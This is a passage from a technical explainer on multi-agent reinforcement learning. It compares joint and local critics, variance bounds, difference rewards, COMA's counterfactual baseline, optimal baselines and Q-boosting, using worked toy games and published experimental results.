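2. For a random sample of stored records, the algorithm computes the target $y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_n)$ with $a'_k = \mu'_k(o'_k)$, where $Q'_i$ and $\mu'_k$ are slowly updated copies of the networks. It then moves the critic towards this target.
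3. It changes the actor in the direction that raises the critic's value:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \text{average of } \nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}$$

4. It moves the copies 1 per cent of the way towards the current networks.

Unlike REINFORCE, step 3 uses the slope of the critic with respect to the agent's action, so it needs continuous actions. Lowe and colleagues used a smooth approximation for discrete messages between agents.

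Step 2 makes old records useful. The reward and next state come from the record, but the next actions come from nearly current policies, so the target reflects what the team would do now. An independent learner can't make this correction, because its records don't include its partners' actions.

In step 3, however, the other agents' actions come straight from the replay buffer, so the actor adapts to how its partners used to behave. In the Morning Game, the same averaging can give the gradient the wrong sign. Suppose agent 1 chooses evenly between its actions and has a perfect joint critic, but only 10 per cent of the breakfasts in its buffer include milk. Its gradient estimate then averages −0.15, the same as with the outdated local critic, even if the partner now brings milk half the time and the true gradient is +0.25. A simple fix would be to recompute the partners' actions from their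 current policies, as step 2 already does for the next actions.

### Later actions still depend on the policies

In games with more than one step, even the joint values change when the partners learn. The value of a joint action satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) = r(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \pi(\mathbf{a}' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s', \mathbf{a}')$$

The first joint action is given, but all later ones come from the joint policy $\pi$. Suppose one robot in the crate game keeps lifting half the time while its partner's lifting rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The state value falls from 5 to 0, and the joint action values change as follows:

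| First joint action | Partner lifts half the time | Partner lifts one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 10 | 10 |
| One lifts | 3 | −1 |
| Both wait | 4 | 0 |

The joint critic also goes out of date. Only its value for lifting together stays the same, because that ends the game. Its largest error is 4, compared with 6.4 for a local critic, whose values change from 6.5 to 0.1 for lifting and from 3.5 to −0.1 for waiting.

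So Lowe and colleagues show that old records remain valid, but the values learned from them can still become outdated. Lyu and colleagues agree that non-stationarity affects both types of critic, since both estimate the value of the current joint policy. They expect the joint critic to handle it better because its targets are steadier. In the crate game with $V = 5$, a local critic's target for lifting is either 10 or 3, depending on what the partner did, whereas a joint critic stores these as two separate values.

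### Both critics give the same average gradient

A widespread belief was that joint critics also help agents to cooperate. Lyu and colleagues proved that, if both critics are exact, an actor gets the same gradient on average from either. The reason is that $\nabla \log \pi_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own action, so the partners' actions average out:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \big] = \mathbb{E}_{s, a_i}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[ Q^\pi(s, a_i, a_{-i}) \big]\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \Big]$$
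$$= \mathbb{E}\big[ Q_i^\pi(s, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \big]$$

The same proof works when agents act on private histories, as long as the critics take histories as inputs too.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the Climb Game, in which two agents choose once from three actions and share the reward:

| | Agent 1: $u_1$ | Agent 1: $u_2$ | Agent 1: $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
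| Agent 2: $u_1$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: $u_2$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: $u_3$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's expected reward is $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 \approx -6.3$ for $u_1$ and about 3.7 for $u_3$. Agent 2 also does best with $u_3$, at about 1.7. Both therefore move towards $u_3$, which makes them even less likely to play $u_1$ together and receive 11. If agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between $u_2$ and $u_3$, agent 1 prefers $u_1$ only when agent 2 plays $u_1$ more than 65 per cent of the time.

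A joint critic quickly learns that the agents earn 11 when both play $u_1$. But whenever agent 1 tries $u_1$, its update uses the value for whatever action agent 2 played, which is −30 or 0 two times out of three. In 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on $u_3$ and earned 5, whereas a central controller always found the 11. The outcome with 5 isn't an equilibrium, because agent 2 could switch to $u_2$ for a reward of 6, after which agent 1 could do the same for 7. Presumably the policies had become too deterministic to explore these switches.

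The same thing happened in Move Box, where two agents have to push a heavy box together. The reward is 10 for reaching a nearby destination and 100 for a distant one. The agents chose the nearby one with either kind of critic.

### Where the noise comes from

Lyu and colleagues' second theorem shows that, with exact critics, the gradient estimate from a joint critic has at least as much variance as the one from a local critic. This doesn't contradict the case for joint critics made by Lowe and colleagues, who introduced them partly because policy gradients are so noisy with several agents. They were comparing their method with REINFORCE, which uses sampled returns, rather than with local critics.

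The law of total variance puts all three in order. For a given state and own action, the variance of the return has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G \mid s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[ \operatorname{Var}(G \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \,\big|\, s, a_i \big] + \operatorname{Var}\big( Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) \,\big|\, s, a_i \big)$$

The first part of the variance comes from randomness that remains after every agent has acted, such as chance events and later actions. An exact joint critic removes it. The second part comes from the partners' current actions, and only an exact local critic removes both. For a single decision, the joint critic therefore has no more variance than the sampled return, and the local critic has no more than the joint critic.

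The two example games show how much this matters. The estimates in each column have the same average, 0.25 in the Morning Game and 0.75 in the crate game, and the table gives their variances:

| What multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ | Morning Game | Crate game | Morning Game, baseline of 1 | Crate game, baseline of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled return | 0.56 | 9.77 | 0.31 | 3.52 |
| Exact joint critic | 0.56 | 7.81 | 0.31 | 1.56 |
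| Exact local critic | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the Morning Game, the joint critic does no better than the raw return. The game ends after each agent makes one choice, so the critic's value for the breakfast is the reward the agents just received. In the crate game the critic helps, because it removes the effect of luck in all later attempts to lift the crate.

The extra variance of the joint critic compared with the local one is exactly

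$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \operatorname{Var}\big( Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) \mid s, a_i \big)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

For agent 1 in the Morning Game, the partner's coin flip gives the joint value a variance of 2.25 after cereal and 0.25 after pickles. The average is 1.25. Multiplying it by the squared length, 0.25, gives 0.3125, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

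If agents see different things, their partners' observations add noise too. Suppose an agent has to guess a random bit that only its partner can see, and gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. An exact local critic values both guesses at 0, so the agent's policy doesn't change. A joint critic that sees the bit values each guess at +1 or −1, depending on the bit, with a variance of 1. The agent has nothing to learn, so its updates with the joint critic are all noise.

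Lyu and colleagues therefore distinguish variance due to the partners' actions from variance due to their observations. Late in training, as the partners' policies become nearly deterministic, the first kind disappears, but the second can remain for as long as the partners see things that the agent can't.

### What happened in the experiments

Lyu and colleagues found little difference between the critics on most of the tasks they tried, including StarCraft battles. Where the difference was clear, the local critics usually did better.

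One such task was Dec-Tiger. Two agents stand in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step they can open a door or listen, which reduces the team's reward by 2 and lets each agent hear the tiger's position with 85 per cent accuracy. The team gains 20 if both agents open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

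Agents with a joint critic stopped listening and immediately opened a door they had settled on in advance, which gives an average reward of −15. Agents with local critics did better. Lyu and colleagues argue that the joint critic's noisier updates kept changing the policies, so each agent had trouble predicting which door the other would open. Listening raises the reward only once the agents have learned to coordinate it well. If both agents listen twice and then each opens the door that sounds safer, they open different doors about a quarter of the time, and their average reward is −16.2, which is worse than if they open an agreed door without listening.

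In Cleaner, two agents earn rewards for visiting new places in a maze with two separate paths. They should split up, but with a joint critic both took the longer path. Lyu and colleagues again attribute this to unstable policies, because an agent that wanders on its own path visits too few new places to make splitting up worthwhile.

Lyu and colleagues used Capture Target to test the effect of the partners' observations. Two agents have to catch a moving target at the same moment, on grids ranging from 4×4 to 12×12. As the grid grew, the joint critic fell behind the local ones. They attribute this to variance from observations alone, but that seems too strong. A larger grid also gives the joint critic many more combinations of histories to learn, so its values may have been less accurate.

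### Values that are easier to learn

All the theorems above assume exact critics, but in practice critics have to learn their values while the policies change. The joint critic has an advantage here. If the Morning Game partner jumps from $p = 0.1$ to $p = 0.5$, an exact joint critic stays exact, so the agent's gradient estimate averages the correct 0.25 from the next breakfast on. With a baseline of 1, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.56. The local critic with a learning rate of 0.1 needed about five tries of each dish to adjust, but its noise was only about 0.09.

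This probably helps explain why MADDPG reached the right landmark in 84 per cent of episodes in the speaker and listener task, while the same algorithm with local critics did so in only 32 per cent. The replay buffer was full of old behaviour, so exact local critics were not a realistic alternative.

Lyu and colleagues point out that training has to average over partners at some stage. A local critic does this averaging while learning its values, which makes them slow to adapt, whereas a joint critic leaves it to the actor's updates, which makes those updates noisy. They describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, and conclude that stable policy updates mattered more than stable values in their tasks.

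A third option, if the training program knows the partners' current policies, is to average the joint critic's values over the partners' actions. For cereal at $p = 0.5$, this gives $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.5$, the exact local value, with no lag and no noise from the partner's choice. But ten partners with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, so the program would have to sample some of them. If the partners also have private histories, it would need to average over those too, which is much harder.

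### A bound on the extra noise

The bound by Kuba and colleagues on how much variance an exact joint critic adds, compared with an exact local one, rests on their split of the joint advantage into one contribution per agent:

$$A^\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^n A^i(s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, a_i)$$

Each term averages over the actions of the agents that come later. The sum telescopes, so the decomposition holds for any ordering of the agents. In the Morning Game, when each agent chooses its actions with equal probability, cereal with milk has an advantage of $3 - 1 = 2$. Choosing cereal raises the expected reward from 1 to 1.5, and then choosing milk raises it to 3.

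From this decomposition, they show that the variance of the joint advantage is at most the sum of the variances of the agents' local advantages, which take everyone else's actions as given. Applying this to all agents except $i$ leads to the bound

$$\operatorname{Var}[g_i^{\text{joint}}] - \operatorname{Var}[g_i^{\text{local}}] \le \frac{B_i^2}{1 - \gamma^2} \sum_{j \ne i} \varepsilon_j^2 \le (n-1)\, \frac{(\varepsilon B_i)^2}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

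Here $g_i$ is agent $i$'s gradient estimate, with the critic named above it, and $B_i$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla \log \pi_i$. $\varepsilon_j$ is the largest absolute local advantage of agent $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest of the $\varepsilon_j$. The factor $1/(1 - \gamma^2)$ comes from adding up the time steps and is 1 for a one-step game.

For agent 1 in the Morning Game, $B_1 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1.5$, so the bound is 0.56, compared with an actual excess of 0.31. The bound can be much looser, as in the earlier game that rewards ten agents only if all play 1. If each agent's parameter is its probability of playing 1, starting at 0.5, then $B_i = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the bound is 9. The actual excess is 0.0039, about 2,300 times smaller. The other nine agents all play 1 only one time in 512, but the bound uses the largest local advantage as if it always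 applied. As the team grows, the bound rises while the actual excess shrinks.

The theorem therefore shows only that the excess grows at most linearly with team size if the other quantities stay fixed, not that joint critics always get noisier in larger teams. Kuba and colleagues also derived a baseline that minimises the variance of the joint critic's estimate.

### Critics that see the state instead of the histories

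When agents see only part of the state, many algorithms give the critic the true state during training instead of the agents' histories. The state is usually much shorter and easier to learn from. But Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that even an exact critic of this kind can bias the gradient.

The agents' future actions depend on what they have observed, so two histories can imply the same probabilities for the state but lead to different actions afterwards, and so have different values. A critic that sees only the state has to give both histories the same average value.

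The error can be large in Dec-Tiger. Suppose rewards are undiscounted and the agents' policy is to listen twice and then open the door that sounds safer. At the start, listening has a value of −16.2. If both agents have already heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door would be worth about 17.9. (The paper gives 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for the extra listen.) The state contains only the tiger's position, so a state-based critic assigns listening a value of −18.2 in both situations. Because the state doesn't record how many times the agents have listened, this value corresponds to agents that listen three times on average instead of twice. It also ignores what they have learned by listening.

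Lyu and colleagues suggest giving the critic both the state and the histories. This removes the bias, but adds variance, because the value now also changes with parts of the state that the agents can't infer. With exact critics, the critic with histories and state has at least as much variance as the joint critic with histories alone, which has at least as much as the local critic.

Even so, the critic given both histories and state usually did as well as the others in their experiments, and often did better on the more complicated tasks. They recommend it as the default for unfamiliar tasks. Its values were easier to learn, which apparently mattered more than its extra variance.

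State-based critics also did well in some tasks, including most of the StarCraft battles. There, units that an agent can't see rarely affect what it should do, so its current observation is almost enough to act on and the bias is small. In Move Box, the bias even seems to have helped, since the agents that pushed the box to the distant destination were those with a state-based critic. This benefit is hard to rely on, because nothing in the theory implies that the bias will lead to better policies.

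### Teammates outside the learner's control

A joint critic can also reduce noise if it serves as a baseline. McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, studied teams in which some agents learn and others follow fixed policies that the learner doesn't control. These other teammates vary from episode to episode. They asked whether the critic should see those teammates' histories during training, even though the learning agents never do.

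The advantage estimate is a return estimate minus the critic's state value. McAlinden and colleagues prove that it is unbiased whether or not an exact critic sees the uncontrolled histories. Whether those histories reduce its variance depends on the action. If both versions use the same return estimate, they help when

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Q_a, V) > \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(V)$$

where $Q_a$ is the value of action $a$, $V$ is the state value, and both vary with the uncontrolled teammates' histories. The baseline has to be high for the same teammates that make this particular action pay off.

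Their example has two learning agents and four uncontrolled ones. Each plays 0 or 1, and the team earns a reward of 1 if all six play the same number. In half of the episodes, each uncontrolled agent plays 0 with probability 0.9. In the other half, each of them plays 1 with probability 0.75. The learning agents always match each other, and both play 0 80 per cent of the time. Telling the critic which kind of uncontrolled agents are present reduces the variance of the advantage estimate for playing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124.

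If the learning agents instead play 0 only 20 per cent of the time, the same critic makes the estimate for playing 0 noisier. The team now does better on average with the teammates who mostly play 1, so the baseline is high when playing 0 is likely to fail. The paper reports that the variance rises from 0.221 to 0.281, but the terms in its calculation add up to 0.265.

McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the joint baseline still helps on average over the actions that the policy takes. With exact critics and the same return estimate, this follows from the fact that $V$ is the policy's average of the $Q_a$:

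$$\sum_a \pi(a) \big[ \operatorname{Var}(Q_a) - \operatorname{Var}(Q_a - V) \big] = 2 \operatorname{Cov}\Big( \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q_a,\, V \Big) - \operatorname{Var}(V) = \operatorname{Var}(V) \ge 0$$

In the counterexample, the average variance does fall slightly, from 0.151 to 0.147. But this doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient, because a rare action has a larger $\nabla \log \pi$, so its errors get more weight. If the learning pair's only parameter is its log-odds of playing 0, the variance of the gradient estimate rises from 0.034 to 0.039.

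In their experiments, critics that saw the uncontrolled teammates' histories did at least as well as those that didn't. The team trained two existing algorithms on the six-agent game, on a hunting task called Stag Hunt, and on a StarCraft battle of eight soldiers against nine. In Stag Hunt, the joint critic significantly improved one algorithm's results with three of four types of teammate. In StarCraft, it significantly improved the other algorithm's results with all five types tested, but made no significant difference to the first's. The uncontrolled teammates never learned, so these results are evidence about noise from unfamiliar partners and don't test how well a joint critic keeps up with partners that change.

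## Which baselines cut the noise without adding bias?

An unbiased baseline must not depend on the agent's own action, but it may depend on the partners' actions, because agents choose independently given the state. A baseline that uses the partners' actions can remove much of the noise they cause.

### Difference rewards

When a team shares one reward, each agent gets credit and blame for everything its teammates do. Difference rewards, which Amato traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action $c_i$ instead:

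$$D_i = r(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - r(s, c_i, a_{-i})$$

The second term does not depend on the agent's action, so any action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward. Computing that term requires the reward function or a simulator that can replay the same moment with only that agent's action changed.

The default action also has to be chosen well. If agent 1's default in the Morning Game is pickles, $D_1$ is 3 for cereal with milk, −1 for cereal with vodka, and 0 whenever the agent picks pickles. At even odds, the gradient estimate has a variance of 0.5625, the same as with the plain return. Using cereal as the default gives the same variance.

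The aristocrat utility, also from Wolpert and Tumer, needs no default action. It subtracts the average reward over the agent's own policy, with the partners' actions held fixed. This average is 1.5 if the partner brings milk and 0.5 if it brings vodka. The gradient estimate is then +0.75 with milk and −0.25 with vodka, whichever dish agent 1 picks. The mean is still 0.25, and the variance falls to 0.25.

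*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) combines difference rewards with REINFORCE. If the reward function is unknown, the algorithm learns a model of it from recorded states, joint actions and rewards, using ordinary regression without bootstrapping. The model can't go out of date as the partners learn, because the game fixes the reward function.

In games with several steps, however, their estimator is biased. It replaces the return with a discounted sum of difference rewards:

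$$\Delta G_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \Big[ r_{t+l} - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s_{t+l})\, r(s_{t+l}, b, a_{-i,t+l}) \Big]$$

At every later step, the bracket averages to zero over the agent's own choice, whatever state the agent has reached. Only the first step contributes to the average estimate, so the agent learns nothing about the later consequences of its actions. In the crate game with both robots at even odds, the estimate averages 1.25, while the true gradient is 0.75. The proof that the method is unbiased treats later states as unaffected by the agent's present action, which is valid only in one-step games. Subtracting just the first step's average from the full return would avoid the bias.

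### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, apply the aristocrat utility to action values instead of rewards, so that later consequences do count. Their algorithm, COMA, trains a joint critic $\hat Q$ and gives each agent its own advantage:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = \hat Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, \hat Q(s, b, a_{-i})$$

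Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s own history of observations and actions. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the team's expected value if agent $i$ redrew its action while the other agents kept theirs.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each of agent $i$'s actions, so a single forward pass gives all the values in the formula. This avoids a separate output for every joint action, which would make the network far too large. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic has 10 outputs instead of 100,000. All agents share the same critic, so the program can process them in one batch.

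The counterfactual baseline helps most when teammates do unrelated work. Suppose $N$ robots each deliver a parcel and flip a coin to choose between a short road, which earns the team 1, and a detour, which earns 0. With the team's average total reward as the baseline, the variance of one robot's gradient estimate is $0.0625\,(N-1)$, all of it from the other robots' coin flips. The standard deviation is three times the gradient with 10 robots and about ten times with 100. The counterfactual baseline subtracts everything the other robots earned, so with an exact critic the estimate always equals the true gradient, 0.25, for any $N$.

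Kuba and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Their bound on a joint critic's excess variance over a local critic grows with the number of agents, but with COMA's baseline the bound becomes

$$\frac{(\varepsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

which contains only agent $i$'s own largest local advantage $\varepsilon_i$ and the largest length $B_i$ of its $\nabla \log \pi_i$. It can still be large if, for example, one agent can undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action.

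Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four StarCraft battles. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only as far as its weapons could reach. The table gives each method's average win percentage over 35 training runs.

| Battle | Local critic, state values | Local critic, action values | Joint critic, state values | Joint critic, action values minus state values | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
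| 3 marines | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns are the best test of the baseline, because both methods use a joint critic for action values. COMA was ahead by 4 to 10 percentage points, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in three of the four battles. In the last battle, a hand-written rule that runs into range and attacks one enemy at a time still did better than COMA, winning 63 per cent of the time.

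Lower sampling noise may not explain the whole difference. The method in the second-to-last column learns its state values with a separate network, whose errors are unrelated to those of the action values. COMA computes both the action value and the baseline from the same critic, so if the critic is 2 too high for every action the agent could take, subtracting the baseline cancels the error.

### How low can a baseline go?

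In the Morning Game at even odds, COMA has the same variance as the aristocrat utility because the game ends after one step, so the action values are the rewards. That variance is 0.25, the lowest any baseline can reach. The best constant baseline has a variance of 0.3125.

If we fix the partner's action and average the estimate over agent 1's own choice, we get +0.75 when the partner brings milk and −0.25 when it brings vodka. A baseline adds zero to each average, so the two stay 1 apart whatever the baseline is. Because the partner chooses by coin flip, this gap contributes 0.25 to the estimate's variance, which no baseline can remove.

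Kuba and colleagues split the variance of a joint critic's estimate at one time step in the same way. Writing $g(b)$ for the estimate with baseline $b$, they have

$$\operatorname{Var}[g(b)] = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s\big[\mathbb{E}[g \mid s]\big]}_{\text{state}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a_{-i}}[\mathbb{E}[g \mid s, a_{-i}]]\big]}_{\text{partners' actions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a_{-i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a_i}[g(b)]\big]}_{\text{own action}}$$

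Only the last term depends on the baseline. To remove the middle term, the estimator has to average over the partners' actions, as an exact local critic does.

### The optimal baseline

COMA's baseline happens to remove all the noise from the agent's own action when the agent chooses between two actions at even odds. In general it does not. To find the baseline that minimises this noise, fix the state and the partners' actions, and write $g = \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. The variance over the agent's own action is

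$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - b)^2 \lVert g \rVert^2\big] - \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[Q\, g] \big\rVert^2$$

The second term does not contain $b$. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives the optimal baseline of Kuba and colleagues:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Q\, \lVert g \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2\big]}$$

This is an average of the action values in which actions count for more if they move the parameters further.

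With two actions, the rule has a simple form. Each action's value gets the *other* action's probability as its weight. Suppose agent 1 picks cereal 90 per cent of the time and the partner brings milk. COMA's baseline is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.7$, while the optimal one is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.3$. If the partner keeps flipping its coin, the variances are:

| Baseline | Variance at 90 per cent cereal |
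|---|---|
| None | 0.073 |
| Counterfactual (COMA) | 0.320 |
| Optimal | 0.032 |

COMA is more than four times as noisy here as REINFORCE with no baseline. The extra noise comes from the rare breakfasts with pickles and milk. Their return is 0, which is 2.7 below the baseline, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is −0.9, so the estimate is +2.43. The correct average for breakfasts with milk is 0.27. With the optimal baseline, the estimate is 0.27 for either dish served with milk, and all the remaining variance comes from the partner.

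The exact formula is too expensive for a large network, because the program would have to compute the gradient with respect to thousands of parameters for every possible action. Kuba and colleagues therefore use only the gradient with respect to the network's last layer, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. Its squared length for action $a$ is $1 + \lVert \pi \rVert^2 - 2\pi(a)$, where $\lVert \pi \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. The weights of this surrogate baseline are therefore

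$$x(a) \propto \pi(a)\big(1 + \lVert \pi \rVert^2 - 2\pi(a)\big)$$

and need nothing beyond the action probabilities. For continuous actions, the program estimates the baseline from sampled actions, 1,000 per decision in the experiments.

Their worked example has three actions, with the partners' actions held fixed:

| Action | Probability | Value | Weight in the optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
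| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.43 |

COMA's baseline is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 11.7$, and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. Kuba and colleagues report a variance of 1,321 without a baseline, 1,015 with COMA's and 673 with the optimal one. The COMA variance should be 1,020, because 0.1 × 114.49 × 0.64 is 7.327, not 2.327 as they calculated.

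The remaining 673 is still a lot, because one number can't cancel the noise of three actions at once. But the critic has already supplied the value of every action the agent could have taken. The program could therefore skip the sampling and compute the average over the agent's own actions directly:

$$\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \hat Q(s, a, a_{-i})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

An agent can compute its policy gradient by summing over all its own discrete actions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one. For a given state and fixed partners' actions, this estimate has zero variance, so no baseline can lower it further, however many actions there are. It has the same average as COMA's estimate when both use the same critic, so it has the same bias if the critic is wrong.

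In Kuba and colleagues' experiments, the optimal baseline raised COMA's rewards on three easy StarCraft maps. COMA does badly on harder maps, so there they used a multi-agent version of PPO, and the optimal baseline raised its win rate in one battle from zero to 90 per cent. They also tested the baseline in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where each agent controls one part of a robot, such as a leg. Performance improved on most of these tasks, with the biggest gain at six agents, the largest number they tried in MuJoCo.

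The experiments measured noise as the standard deviation of the gradient's length during training. The optimal baseline reduced it by only 3 to 9 per cent on the robots, but by two-thirds in a StarCraft battle of three units against five. This is an indirect measure, since the true gradient also changes as the policy improves. The comparison also left out generalized advantage estimation (GAE), because GAE needs state values and the optimal baseline needs action values. So the results show that the optimal baseline is better than a state-value baseline with the same kind of critic, but not that it improves on PPO in its usual form, which uses GAE.

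### Games where good play stays random

Partners in a cooperative game often stop acting randomly as the team learns, but in many competitive games with hidden information, players must keep randomizing because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Fan and Farina (2026) show in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that this randomness makes GAE noisy even with a perfect critic.

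They use a sequential version of matching pennies as their example. The first player chooses heads or tails, and the second then chooses without seeing the first coin. At the equilibrium both play heads half the time, so heads and tails are both worth 0 to the first player, and the true advantage of either is 0. An exact state-value critic also assigns 0 to every position before the end of the game. But with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, GAE computes the return minus the state value, which is +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. The advantage estimate therefore has a variance of 1, even though neither action is better than the other.

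The noise in GAE's estimate comes from later actions. With an exact critic, and with chance events treated as the moves of an extra player, each temporal-difference error in GAE's sum is the advantage of the action taken at that step. The later errors average zero, but each one adds noise unless the policy at that step is deterministic or all the actions it might take are equally good. Setting $\lambda = 0$ would remove these errors, but the estimate would then depend entirely on the critic's next prediction.

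Fan and Farina's alternative, Q-boosting, uses a joint critic for action values. It computes state values as averages over the current policy, $\bar V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat Q(s,a)$, and estimates the advantage as

$$\hat A_t = \hat Q(s_t, a_t) - \bar V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\lambda\gamma)^l \big[ r_{t+l} + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+l+1}) - \hat Q(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}) \big]$$

If the critic is exact, every bracketed term is zero and only the true advantage remains. In matching pennies, the estimate is then 0 in every game.

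With $\lambda = 1$, most of the terms cancel:

$$\hat A_t = G_t - \bar V(s_t) + \sum_{u > t} \gamma^{u-t} \big[ \bar V(s_u) - \hat Q(s_u, a_u) \big]$$

This is the sampled return with a baseline, plus a correction for the randomness of each later action. If a player draws an unusually good action at $s_u$, the bracket subtracts the estimated gain. Each bracket averages to zero over the actions at $s_u$, even if $\hat Q$ is wrong, so the corrections add no bias.

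This also avoids the limit on baselines. If agent 1 moves first in the Morning Game, agent 2's choice of drink counts as a later action, and Q-boosting averages over it. With an exact critic, agent 1's gradient estimate is then always 0.25, so it has zero variance. Agent 2's variance stays at 0.25 because the state already contains agent 1's dish when agent 2 moves.

Fan and Farina's theorem has two parts. The first is that with $\lambda = 1$, episodes from the current policies and any fixed critic, the gradient estimate is unbiased. The second covers every $\lambda$ above 0. If some later state has actions of different value, Q-boosting has a smaller mean squared error than GAE with an exact critic, provided that no action value is wrong by more than

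$$\xi = \frac{\sqrt{\Gamma}}{(1+\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} (\lambda\gamma)^k}$$

$\Gamma$ is the variance that later actions add to GAE, and $L$ is the number of moves left. In matching pennies $\xi$ is 1/4, but the condition is stricter in longer games. With 100 moves left, $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and advantages with a standard deviation of 1 at every move, $\xi$ is about 0.08, and the critic's error must not exceed it for any state or action. A neural network is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so even with a less accurate critic, Q-boosting may still do better than GAE.

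### VRPO in games, cards and poker

Variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO) is PPO with Q-boosting in place of GAE. It also trains its critic partly on a replay buffer that holds the last 64 batches of games, while the policies learn only from the newest batch. A training iteration takes 4 to 9 per cent longer than with multi-agent PPO.

Fan and Farina first tested VRPO in three two-player games: tic-tac-toe with hidden marks, Hex with hidden stones on a 3×3 board, and Liar's Dice. Each game has more than 20 million situations that a player can tell apart, but is small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much a player could gain, on average, by switching to the best reply against the others' fixed policies, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. VRPO's exploitability was more than 15 per cent lower than that of four other policy-gradient methods, including independent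 and multi-agent PPO.

That lead depends on a penalty that keeps policies close to uniformly random. The table compares two penalty strengths, and lower numbers are better.

| Game | VRPO, penalty 0.1 | Best other method, penalty 0.1 | VRPO, penalty 0.05 | Best other method, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Hex | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.095 |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.140 | 0.103 |
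| Liar's Dice | 0.099 | 0.111 | 0.127 | 0.102 |

VRPO was clearly ahead at 0.1 but behind in all three games at 0.05. If each method uses the better of its two settings, VRPO's lead shrinks to 9 per cent in Hex, 14 per cent in tic-tac-toe and 3 per cent in Liar's Dice. The Liar's Dice lead is well within the uncertainty.

Changing $\lambda$ gives better evidence for the diagnosis. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0 improved multi-agent PPO, whose critic has full information, in all three games, as expected if noise from later actions is a problem. In tic-tac-toe, for example, its exploitability fell from 0.117 to 0.106. Independent PPO, whose critic has only one player's information, got worse. VRPO's results hardly depended on $\lambda$.

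The larger tests were on card games. In Dou Dizhu, a Chinese game, one player (the landlord) plays against two others (the peasants). Q-boosting has to add up the values of all available actions, and a single turn can offer thousands. Fan and Farina therefore split each turn into smaller decisions with at most 35 options. After 55 hours of training on four graphics cards, VRPO beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 points per deal (standard error 0.004). It had overtaken PerfectDou after about 40 per cent of the training steps PerfectDou used. PerfectDou was trained with multi-agent PPO, but the two programs also differ in their networks and rewards, so the result does not isolate the effect of the estimator.

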